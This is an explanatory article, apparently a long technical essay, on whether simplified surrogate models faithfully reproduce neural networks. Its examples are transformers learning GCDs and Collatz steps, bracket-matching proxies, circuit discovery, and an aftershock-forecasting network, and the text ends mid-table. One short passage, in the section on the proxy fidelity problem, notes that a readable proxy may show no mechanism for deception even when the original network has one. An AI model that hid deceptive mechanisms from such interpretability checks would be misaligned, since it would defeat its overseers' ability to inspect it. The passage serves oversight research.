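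After each epoch, Charton measured the network's accuracy on 100,000 random pairs. A second test, with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, measured how many of these GCDs the network got right. The results can differ widely because the GCD of two random numbers is k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 60.8% for a GCD of 1 and 0.006% for a GCD of 100. A baseline that always answers 1 is therefore right on about 60.8% of random pairs but gets only one of the 100 GCDs right.

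The networks read each number as a list of digits, and Charton varied the base. In base 2, for example, the digits count ones, twos, fours and eights, so 12 is written 1100. The base determines which divisors are easy to spot. In base 10, the last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides a number, and the last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does, but the final digits don't show whether 3 does. In base 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5, the last digit also shows whether 3 divides the number. Because 31 is prime, the last digit in base 31 shows only whether the number is a multiple of 31.

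### Three rules for the transformer's answers

Charton summarised the trained networks' behaviour as follows.

1. A network gives the same answer for practically all pairs with the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, they are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest number on this list that divides the GCD.

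The GCD of 420,060 and 600,180 is 60. In base 10, their last two digits are 60 and 80, which shows that 20 divides both. The largest number on the base-10 list that divides 60 is also 20, so the rules predict that the transformer will answer 20 instead of 60. In other bases, the rules predict other answers for the same pair.

| Base | Primes dividing it | Rules' answer (true GCD: 60) | GCDs up to 100 the network got right | Network's accuracy | Accuracy calculated from the rules |
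|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 20 | 13 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 15 | 9 | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 60 | 27 | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 31 | 31 | 1 | 2 | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 60 | 38 | 96.8% | 97.0% |

The last column assumes that the network recognises every power of the base's primes. It is then right whenever the GCD has no other prime factor, which happens with probability

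6/π² × (product of p²/(p² − 1) over the primes p that divide the base)

For base 10, this is 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24 = 84.4%. Charton's appendix uses a different formula for bases with more than one prime factor, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15. Both are well above the measured scores, and Charton attributes such shortfalls to prime powers that the network had not learned. The appendix formula looks wrong, since the product above fits both scores to within half a point. Unlearned powers do explain the score for base 210, where the network never learned to recognise 8. That lowers the calculated accuracy from 97.0% to 95.5%, which matches the measured score.

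The table also shows that high accuracy can mean little here, since the base-420 network is right on 97% of random pairs but gets 62 of the first 100 GCDs wrong.

### Predicting the errors

Matching the network's accuracy would not be enough to make these rules a good surrogate. A rival set of rules for base 10 could give the correct GCD when it is on the list and 1 otherwise. It would be right on the same pairs as Charton's rules, and so have the same accuracy on any test set. But for 420,060 and 600,180, Charton's rules predict 20 and the rival predicts 1. The two surrogates disagree on 28% of the random pairs that they both get wrong. Comparing their predictions with the true GCDs cannot show which of them describes the network.

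The network's wrong answers rule out the rival. In base 10, for practically every pair tested, the network answered 2 when the GCD was 6, 5 when it was 15 and 10 when it was 30. This is a demanding test of fidelity, because the network gets 87 of the first 100 GCDs wrong in base 10, and the rules derive each of those wrong answers from the short list of GCDs it gets right.

The rules predict nearly all of the network's answers, but they don't explain how it computes them. Charton inferred from inputs and outputs alone that the network sorts pairs into classes using their final digits. The effect of the base supports this inference, because changing the base changes what the final digits reveal, and the network's answers change to match.

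A follow-up paper, *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025), applied the same approach to a harder calculation. The Collatz sequence halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Given an odd number, the transformers had to predict the odd number reached after one run of upward steps and one run of halvings. From 13, one upward step gives 20, and two halvings give 10 and then 5, so the correct answer is 5.

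The base-11 network was right on 37% of inputs, those with one or two upward steps and a single halving. If an input with so few upward steps needed more halvings, the network typically stopped after one, so its answer for 13 would be 10. This made another 37% of its answers wrong by exactly a power of two. In base 27, 71% of the answers were right and 22% were wrong by a power of two. In nearly all the other errors, the network did the arithmetic for too few upward steps. The 71% score therefore does not show that the network had learned the arithmetic and was failing to determine how many times to repeat it.

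*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser version of this test to large language models. Models from 2025 had to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of slip, shifting one number sideways and carrying wrongly when a column adds up to 9 or 10, account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method sorts errors after they occur, and it checks only the first six digits for a shift and the first wrong digit for a carry, whereas Charton's rules give the entire wrong answer in advance.

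### How long the flat stretches last

Charton's learning curves rise in steps. In base 30, the network soon predicted 17 GCDs correctly. The total rose to 21 around epoch 50, when the network learned to recognise 25 and so also got 50, 75 and 100 right. It reached 25 correct GCDs around epoch 220, after learning to recognise 8, and 27 correct GCDs at epoch 660, after learning to recognise 27. The last flat stretch lasted 440 epochs, or 132 million examples. The order makes sense because in base 30 the last two digits are enough to test for divisibility by 25, while 8 and 27 require three.

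In large bases, the networks also learned some primes that do not divide the base, after long delays. One base-1000 network predicted 13 GCDs correctly by epoch 84, and then its training loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193, and by epoch 220 it predicted 22 GCDs correctly. In base 625, a network learned 1, 5 and 25 within five epochs but did not learn 2 until epoch 634. The delays also varied by chance. Of two base-2401 networks, one learned 2 at epoch 39 and the other at epoch 399. The rules still held as the list grew.

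Several changes to the training data shortened these flat stretches or raised the final level. In base 30, Charton replaced 5% of the examples with pairs whose GCDs were spread evenly from 1 to 100. The network then reached 25 correct GCDs by epoch 30 instead of 250, and 27 by epoch 175 instead of 660. Other changes altered the sizes of the numbers or the mix of GCDs more thoroughly. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, kept the same mix and reused some examples.

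| Change to the training data | Base | Correct GCDs before | Correct GCDs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCD of k made proportional to 1/k in frequency, not 1/k² | 10,000 | 22 | 62 |
| As many one-digit as six-digit numbers in the pairs | 10 | 13 | 48 |
| Both of these changes | 1000 | 22 | 91 |
| 25 million examples, each used about 42 times, in place of a billion used once | 1000 | 27 | 62 |
| A quarter of training spent on the same 50,000 random examples | 1000 | 25 | 67 |

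The first three rows give the best of several runs, and the last two give averages. None of the changes works in every case. The 5% mixture helped in base 30 but lowered the number of correct GCDs in base 1000 from 22 to 15. Making all GCDs equally common raised the base-1000 count to 95, but the network no longer followed the rules. At epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers for pairs whose GCD was 1.

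### What a plateau can mean

The base-1000 curve up to epoch 180 does not show whether the network had finished learning. A plateau has at least five possible causes, and each would produce some result that the others would not.

| Possible cause | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| The inputs hold no more information | The plateau equals a ceiling calculated from all the inputs, and no model or training method gets past it |
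| The model is too small | A larger model trained on the same data levels off higher |
| Training is stuck | The same model gets past the plateau on the same mix of data after a change in how it trains or where it starts |
| The data rarely show the needed cases | The errors are concentrated in rare cases, and making those cases more common removes them |
| The metric is too coarse | A finer measure of the same network's predictions improves while the headline score stays flat |

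For the GCD networks, the first cause is easy to exclude because the digits determine both numbers, so the ceiling is 100%, and because the curves rose again. But even a plateau at a calculated value can reflect the information a model is using at the time rather than all the information in the data. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from language models trained on invented biographies. The researchers calculated the best loss possible for a model that has learned how common each birthplace or employer is but nothing about any individual. The models levelled off at exactly that value and later improved on it. The same caution applies to the Möbius plateau, where the remainders held more information than the networks used.

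Network size is not the cause either. In base 30, Charton's smallest network (300,000 parameters) was 93.3% accurate and the largest (714 million) 93.4%. In base 31, networks of every size were about 61% accurate.

The effects of rare cases and stuck training are harder to tell apart. A GCD of 27 occurs in only about 250 of the 300,000 examples in an epoch. The 5% mixture made such cases more common and the plateau much shorter, which is good evidence that rarity was slowing the base-30 network. Rarity can't fully explain the results in base 1000, because Charton and Kempe chose their repeated examples at random. Rare GCDs were no more common than before, yet the same kind of network got much further in the same number of training steps. Choosing examples with small numbers or large GCDs to repeat brought little or no further benefit. Training on fresh examples must therefore have failed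 to find a solution that the network could represent and the data could support.

The Collatz networks give similar evidence. When Charton and Narayanan made all numbers of upward steps from 1 to 16 equally common in training, accuracy in the odd bases fell to about zero. This counts against explaining the plateaus by the rarity of inputs with many upward steps, whose frequency halves with each further step. They also tried an apparently easier task, in which the network had to output only the number of upward steps and the number of halvings. In odd bases, it answered "1 and 1" every time and never got past 25%. Networks that had to calculate the full answer, which requires the same two numbers, reached as much as 89% in those bases. Charton and Narayanan suggest that always giving the simple answer corresponds to a local minimum, a setting of the parameters that no small adjustment improves.

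Another way to test for stuck training is to supply the part the network has not yet learned. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Its attention layer determines which inputs each output draws on. The share of attention on the correct inputs rose steadily while the loss hardly moved, so the layer was making progress that the loss did not reflect. Multiplying the attention on those inputs by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged it. When Gopalani and Hu started a network with attention weights from a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. Starting it with other trained parts made little difference, which indicates that the attention layer was the bottleneck.

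A metric can hide progress in the GCD networks too. Learning 27 and 54 in base 30 adds only 0.1 percentage points to accuracy, about as much as the score varies by chance between two test sets of 100,000 pairs, but it clearly raises the count of correct GCDs. The contrast is greater for a base-10 network that Charton trained on pairs whose GCDs were equally common. Its test loss stayed flat and its accuracy fell from 81% to 6% between two consecutive epochs, while its count of correct GCDs rose in steps from 10 to 17 during training. The network was sorting pairs into finer and finer classes, but for each class it predicted an arbitrary GCD from that class, and its choice changed from epoch to epoch. Its accuracy depended mostly on whether it predicted 1 for the class that contained 1.

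### Delayed generalization

A held-out score can also stay flat after the network has learned its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so that 95 + 4 = 2. They gave it half of all the division problems and held out the rest. The network answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out problems improved very little until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at about step 1,000,000. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking", and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces it for addition. A researcher who stopped at step 50,000 would have had good reason to think that the network could only memorise.

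Charton also calls the late steps in the GCD curves "grokking" but notes that the resemblance is partial, because those networks always trained on new examples and so could not master a training set first. The division network answered every training problem, so it was large enough to store them and its training did reduce the loss. The gap between its training and held-out scores may therefore be due to the number of different training examples. Power and colleagues found that with larger training sets, the training and held-out curves rose almost together. Near the smallest workable training set for one of their tasks, removing 1% of the data increased the time to generalize by 40–50%.

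In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) predicted how much data networks would need in different number bases before training any of the networks in the comparison. The task was a single Collatz step, n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones. When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry to the next digit depends only on the current digit, whereas in base 8 a carry can affect a long chain of digits. Gomezjurado Gonzalez therefore expected networks to need fewer examples in base 6, even though numbers have more digits in that base. They needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. For 5n + 1, the same reasoning favours bases 10 and 20, and those bases did turn out to be the easy ones.

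Gomezjurado Gonzalez also looked for progress inside a base-8 network during the delay. At step 2,000, before the network generalized around step 44,000, a probe could identify the first digit of the correct answer from the network's internal activity with 94% accuracy. The same probe scored 85% on an untrained network and 61% on the raw input digits, so the network had already learned something useful. The probe also identified the remainder when n is divided by 16 with 100% accuracy, but it did equally well on the untrained network and the raw digits, so that score is not evidence of learning.

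## Balanced brackets: simplified models that match on familiar inputs and diverge on new ones

Charton's rules predicted a transformer's answers for number pairs from the same range as its training data. A small model can pass such a test and still fail on other kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues measured how fidelity, the agreement between a small model and the network it represents, changes with the inputs. They used balanced brackets, a task where the correct answer is always known.

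A sequence of brackets is balanced if every closing bracket has the same type as the most recent bracket still open. For example, `( { } )` is balanced and `( { ) }` is not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, which reaches 2 in `( { } )`. The experiments used a language with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on 200,000 balanced sequences to predict each next symbol. They scored the predictions of closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets. The score counted only the choice among the 20 closing types, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

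They built test sets of 20,000 sequences that differed from the training data in specific ways. The examples below show what each set could contain if `( { } )` were the only training sequence.

| Test set | How it differs from the training data | Example | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Same pattern of opening and closing, other bracket types | `{ ( ) }` | Perfect |
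| Unseen structures | New pattern, same maximum depth | `( ) { }` | Nearly perfect |
| Greater depth | Deeper nesting than in training, up to 20 in the experiment | `( { ( ) } )` | About 75% |

### The transformer and a human-written algorithm

The transformer had two layers, each with one attention head, and represented every symbol as a list of 32 numbers. An attention head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position so far. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The head outputs an average of the information at these positions, weighted by their shares, which add up to 1.

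In 2021, Yao and colleagues wrote an algorithm by hand that solves the task with this architecture. For example, after `( { } { }`, it finds the next closing bracket as follows.

1. The first attention head counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and averages them. The result is 1/5, which is the current depth divided by the number of symbols.
2. A small network after the head converts this value into a separate code for each depth.
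3. The second attention head looks for the most recent opening bracket with the same depth code as the current position. The depths after the five symbols are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so it finds the first symbol, `(`, and the next closing bracket must be `)`.

The trained transformer resembled this algorithm. Its first head spread attention widely and separated opening from closing brackets, and its second head attended mostly to the correct opening bracket. But the first head also encoded the type and position of each bracket, which the algorithm does not need at that stage. Friedman and colleagues say that the transformer may have been using another algorithm as well.

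### Three ways to simplify one attention head

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second head and left the rest of the transformer as it was.

- **Projection.** They collected the keys and queries for 1,000 training sequences and found the directions along which these lists of numbers were most spread out, using a method called singular value decomposition. They then kept only the first few of the 32 dimensions.
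- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the average of its nearest group.
- **Single-position attention.** They gave all the attention to the best-matching position. This change requires no data.

Researchers often use projection and clustering to make a network's internal activity readable, for instance by plotting it in two dimensions. Each resulting proxy is the trained transformer with one part made coarser and all other parameters kept, whereas the surrogates described so far were written from scratch.

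With only four dimensions, the projected version made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the sequences with seen structures. On unseen structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's. Clustering gave the same pattern. The original was still almost always right on unseen structures, so nearly every disagreement there was a mistake by the proxy. Anyone who used these proxies to predict the transformer's score on new structures would therefore have underestimated it.

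An ordinary held-out sample would have exposed this problem. Sixteen pairs of brackets can form about 35 million patterns, so new sequences drawn from the training distribution almost never repeat a pattern from the training set. Friedman and colleagues drew such a sample, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sequences with unseen structures. The test set of seen structures was unusual because it contained no sequence longer than 30 symbols, and its near-perfect agreement came from these short, easy cases.

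Single-position attention is a clearer example of fidelity that holds within the training distribution and fails outside it. This proxy matched the original transformer closely on both seen and unseen structures and diverged only at greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the transformer often gave the correct bracket the largest share of attention but gave too much to others. If the correct bracket gets 40% and two brackets of one wrong type get 30% each, the weighted average favours the wrong type. The proxy uses only the largest share, so it gets the answer right but fails to predict the transformer's error.

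### Why a simplification drops what matters

Projection keeps the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, which may not be the ones that matter most for the output. In the bracket transformer, one of the strongest directions separated odd depths from even ones. That is enough to pick the right opening bracket in a sequence such as `( { }`, where only one is at an odd depth. In `( ( { } )`, a head that only separates odd from even depths cannot choose between the opening brackets at depths 1 and 3. The proxies' errors fit this explanation, since on unseen structures they typically attended to a position an even number of steps from the correct one.

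Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network that learned to compute two features of its input, one simple and one complicated, and got both right on all the test data. The simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%. A researcher who kept only the directions of greatest variation would conclude that the network computed the simple feature alone. Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, because it shrank when the network learned the complicated feature first.

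The choice of data used to fit the simplification causes a further problem at greater depth. A direction that separates depth 11 from depth 13 may hardly vary in sequences that stop at depth 10, so a projection fitted to those sequences can discard it. When Friedman and colleagues kept eight dimensions, the proxy did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Clustering always has this limitation, because every group average comes from brackets no deeper than 10 and the proxy must treat a bracket at depth 13 as a shallower one. Fitting the simplification to deeper sequences as well might help, as Friedman and colleagues suggest, but not with single-position attention, which they did not fit to any data.

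### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on transformers with four layers of four heads each, which predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the models on about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among characters that the original model got right.

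Agreement was consistently lower for code in JavaScript, PHP and Go than for new Java functions. But it did not visibly drop for Java functions with more deeply nested brackets, probably because the surrounding code often reveals which bracket comes next, so the transformer does not depend on precise matching. When Friedman and colleagues randomised the bracket types and added more of them, the gap became somewhat larger.

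Agreement fell most on words that had already appeared in the function. One head seemed to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came after it. Keeping 16 of this head's 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement fell less on spaces and standard keywords, which depend more on nearby characters. The size of the drop therefore depends on how precisely the network must use the information that the simplification removes.

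Later work found similar failures in much larger models. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied circuits, which are small sets of a network's internal connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task when researchers disable the rest. They tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters and scored each circuit from 0 (no better than disabling everything) to 1 (as good as the full model). In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

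Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants in this way. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7 neither did. They also searched for a single circuit on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and the box questions. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, although the circuit for the box questions alone scored only 0.12 on addition. High fidelity on a mixed set of examples can therefore come from two mechanisms that a researcher has mistaken for one.

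### What carries over to hand-written surrogates

A hand-written rule has no dimensions to discard, so it can't fail in exactly the way a projection does. Without a depth limit, the algorithm by Yao and colleagues would always predict the correct closing bracket, so its agreement with the transformer would equal the transformer's accuracy, which is nearly 100% on unseen structures and about 75% at greater depth. On new structures, it would describe the transformer better than the four-dimensional projection does. At greater depth, it would share single-position attention's fault of reproducing none of the transformer's errors.

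Surrogates fitted to a network's outputs can also behave differently on new inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income, and fitted a linear formula to its outputs. The formula's fidelity, measured by R², was about 0.65 in this range and in the richest tenth, but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. The formula predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range (a typical error of 0.72 against 0.52) but more accurately in the richest tenth (0.84 against 0.93). Fidelity was almost the same in both ranges, so measuring it would not have revealed this reversal.

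A person who writes a rule from familiar examples may also choose the wrong one of several that fit. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of one bracket type as valid or invalid, deliberately using training data that two rules fit. Every valid sequence was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could learn to check the nesting or merely to compare the two counts.

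| Sequence | Kind of input | Equal counts? | Properly nested? | Starts with an opening bracket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `( ( ) )` | Familiar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `( ( )` | Familiar | No | No | Yes |
| `( ) ) (` | New | Yes | No | Yes |
| `) (` | New | Yes | No | No |

All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar inputs. Both written rules are 100% accurate there, so each has a fidelity of at least 99% to every model. On new sequences with equal counts but faulty nesting, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few single-layer models accepted any sequence that started with an opening bracket. They could not have been using that rule on familiar inputs, because it mislabels half of the invalid sequences there. No amount of testing on familiar sequences could have shown which rule described a given model.

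Some models had attention heads that singled out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Models whose heads did this on familiar inputs usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. But these heads did not always produce the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, which removed the pattern. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of these heads but strengthened it in models with another type.

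The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar inputs by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new inputs. Across the models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Someone who writes a surrogate after disabling parts of a network and watching what changes could therefore miss a part that seems unimportant on familiar inputs but is essential on others.

These results suggest testing a simplified model on inputs where rival rules give different answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on methods for studying AI, recommends changing the test inputs so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. Sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting distinguish the two bracket rules in this way.

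*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to readable rules that also cover unfamiliar inputs. Its method translates a small transformer into a program, then removes and simplifies lines as long as the program still gives the same answers on at least 90% of inputs. For brackets of one type nested at most four deep, this produced a four-line program that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far. The program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the sequence if none are open.

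Huang and colleagues trained the transformers on inputs shorter than 50 symbols but measured agreement on lengths up to 150, so the programs also had to match behaviour beyond the training range. However, they simplified the programs using the same range of lengths, so the agreement scores did not test the programs out of distribution. Where a transformer could handle longer inputs, the method worked for all eight general algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for every transformer that could not handle longer inputs, perhaps because no short program exists for those.

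Readable rules are harder to extract from a language model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for patterns of activity in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One rule predicts that a pattern will be active when "then" follows an earlier "If". About 100 rules described most patterns well, though less so in later layers. Many patterns also had exceptions, where another earlier word suppressed the activity. A researcher who reads only examples of strong activity would rarely notice these exceptions, because the activity is missing from them.

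### Small networks that score at chance

A small model can also tell us about a large one when its own accuracy is no better than guessing. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, studied a different kind of "proxy model". Developers train these small language models separately from the large one and use them to compare possible training datasets with less compute.

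Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of several sizes on each of 10 datasets and compared the small models' log losses with those of a 760-million-parameter model trained on the same data. Datasets that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally lowered the large model's loss too, although the small model used 175 times less computation. On two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, small models answered no better than chance, yet their losses correlated highly with the large model's.

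This is possible because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.15 after training on one dataset and 0.20 after training on another, but gives a wrong answer 0.30 in both cases. It is wrong both times, but its log loss falls from 1.90 to 1.61. *DataDecide* (2025) supports this explanation. For very small models, measures based on the probability of the correct answer were at least as good as accuracy at predicting which dataset would suit a larger model.

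The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models, and it rests on only 10 datasets. It also depends on how developers train the small models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which drew on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small models trained with standard settings ranked datasets only roughly as large ones did, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Smaller training steps improved the agreement.

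A surrogate with chance-level accuracy may therefore still have something in common with the reference model, and its graded predictions are worth checking before anyone discards it. But Khaddaj and colleagues measured whether two models respond alike to a change of training data, and models that do can still give different answers to most questions, for different reasons.

### The proxy fidelity problem

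Many researchers now study large language models by training a second, more readable network to reproduce the activity inside the first. The readable network may reproduce the original's behaviour by other means, so a researcher may find mechanisms in it that the original lacks, or miss mechanisms that the original has. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the "proxy fidelity problem" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research into the internal workings of neural networks.

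According to the review, when a readable network replaces all the parts it was trained to imitate, its top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts. Even if they agreed more often, the replacement could still compute its outputs differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this for one popular kind of replacement, using a small logical model whose workings were known. The replacement gave the right outputs but turned a calculation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step calculations.

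Requiring a replacement to match the original's internal activity at every step makes it more likely to use the same mechanism, but does not guarantee it. Two sorting programs that must hold the same list in memory after each step, for example, are probably the same program. Anthropic's interpretability team made this argument in a 2025 note on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, but also constructed examples in which the mechanisms differ despite such matching.

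Barez and colleagues explain why this matters for safety. If researchers search a readable proxy network for a mechanism that produces deception and find none, the original network may still contain one.

The review mainly proposes testing proxies with interchange interventions, in which a researcher copies an internal quantity from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the proxy predicts. The same test works for a hand-written surrogate that has intermediate steps. After `( {`, the bracket algorithm computes a depth of 2 and predicts `}`. If the researcher replaces the transformer's internal signal for depth with the one it has after `(` alone, the algorithm predicts that the transformer's answer will change to `)`. If the transformer still answers `}`, it is not using that signal as the algorithm does. The results of Li and colleagues and of Rai and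 colleagues suggest repeating the test on new kinds of input, because part of a network can affect familiar and new examples differently.

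## Earthquake aftershocks: two different small models with the same score as a deep network

Two small models based on different ideas have matched a deep network at forecasting aftershock locations, and their scores do not show which idea is right. With bracket sequences, researchers know the correct rule and can build inputs on which rival rules disagree, but seismologists have no complete rule for where aftershocks occur and must wait for earthquakes to supply the test cases.

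An earthquake occurs when the rock on either side of a fault suddenly slips. The slip changes the stress, or force per unit area, in the surrounding crust, and smaller earthquakes called aftershocks follow the mainshock for months or years. Seismologists have well-tested formulas for how quickly aftershocks become less frequent, but their locations are harder to forecast. The most widely used physical criterion is the Coulomb stress change on a nearby fault:

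ΔCS = Δτ + μ′Δσ

Here Δτ is the change in shear stress, which pushes the two sides of the fault past each other. Δσ is the change in stress across the fault, positive if it pulls the sides apart, and μ′ is a friction coefficient, for example 0.4. A positive ΔCS brings the fault closer to slipping. In areas where ΔCS is negative, called stress shadows, the criterion predicts fewer earthquakes than usual.

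### A network trained on stress changes

DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a network to do better. They used 199 published models of how faults had slipped in 118 large earthquakes and divided the crust around each fault into cubes 5 km across, out to 100 km horizontally and down to 50 km. They labelled a cube, or cell, positive if at least one aftershock occurred in it within a year.

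The stress change in a cell has six independent components. The network received the absolute value of each component and the negative of that absolute value, for a total of 12 inputs. It had six hidden layers of 50 units each and 13,451 parameters. The training set contained about three quarters of the earthquakes, and the test set contained the rest.

On the test earthquakes, the network had an AUC of 0.849 and the Coulomb criterion had an AUC of 0.583, where 0.5 is chance. The network's score varied widely between earthquakes. For example, it was 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan and 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan.

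To find out what the network had learned, DeVries and colleagues gave it an invented earthquake with 1 m of slip along a straight 60 km fault. The Coulomb criterion puts the highest risk beyond the two ends of such a fault and a low risk beside it. The network put a high risk within about 10 km of the fault in every direction. They then compared its forecast with 40 simple quantities. Three of these each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the forecast:

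- the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components
- the maximum change in shear stress
- the von Mises yield criterion, a combined measure of stress also used in metallurgy

DeVries and colleagues concluded that these quantities may control how earthquakes trigger aftershocks. Brendan Meade, the senior author, said in an article on PreventionWeb that the network had identified "what physics we should be looking at". According to AFP's *OK computer* (2018), DeVries called the work "a motivating beginning, rather than an ending".

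The 98% shows high fidelity, but it comes from invented earthquakes, not held-out real ones. It is also weak evidence that stress is the cause, because the network received only stress values and so could learn only a function of stress. It received those values without their signs, so it could not have calculated the Coulomb stress change even if that had been the right answer. Distance from the fault was one of the 40 quantities compared with the forecast, and it matched less closely than the best three. However, the comparison used distance itself, not its logarithm, which later turned out to work well.

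### The two formulas

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A single neuron in a network can do the same calculation. With the logarithm of the summed absolute stress components as its only input, the model has two parameters and an AUC of 0.85. It did equally well with the other two stress quantities.

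The two fitted parameters contributed nothing to that score, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cells, and a logistic regression with one input and a positive weight ranks them exactly as the input does. DeVries and colleagues had already reported an AUC of 0.847 for the maximum shear stress alone and for the von Mises criterion alone. Mignan and Broccardo point out that largely the same group had found about 0.85 for such quantities in 2017, before it published the network.

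The network may still have a small advantage. DeVries and colleagues retrained it on 20 versions of the data with only one slip model per earthquake, and it beat both stress quantities in 18 of them. But these versions reuse the same earthquakes, so they are not 20 independent tests. When the researchers kept all the slip models but left out cells far below the slipping part of the fault, the maximum shear stress scored slightly higher than the network (0.838 against 0.833).

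Mignan and Broccardo's second formula contains no stress at all. Its inputs are r, the shortest distance from the cell to the part of the fault that slipped, and d, the average slip, both in metres:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀(r) + 1.16 log₁₀(d)

The model with these three coefficients had an AUC of 0.86. Suppose a fault has slipped by 1 m, so that log₁₀(d) is 0. For a cell 10 km away, r is 10,000 and its logarithm is 4, so z = 10.18 − 9.28 = 0.90 and p = 0.71. For a cell 100 km away, the logarithm is 5, so z = 10.18 − 11.60 = −1.42 and p = 0.19. p falls to 0.5 at about 24 km.

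The odds, p/(1 − p), are 2.46 at 10 km and 0.24 at 100 km, so they fall about tenfold when the distance grows tenfold. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019), a review of 77 studies, notes that this agrees with an established pattern in which aftershocks become rarer as a power of distance. The review also reports that much smaller networks with the original 12 inputs reach 0.85, including one with a single hidden layer of 30 units (421 parameters).

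### Why an output of 0.71 is not a 71% chance

Only 85,850 of the 4,743,090 cells in the original training set (1.8%) contained aftershocks, so a model that always predicted "no aftershock" would be right for about 98% of them. To stop a model from learning only that answer, both teams trained on balanced data, with about as many cells without aftershocks as with them. The models' outputs therefore reflect artificial data in which about half of the cells have aftershocks.

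If the cells without aftershocks were selected at random and the formula has the right shape, multiplying the odds by 0.0184 corrects them. This is the ratio of positive to negative cells in the full data (85,850/4,657,240).

| Distance from a fault with 1 m of slip | Formula's output | Odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
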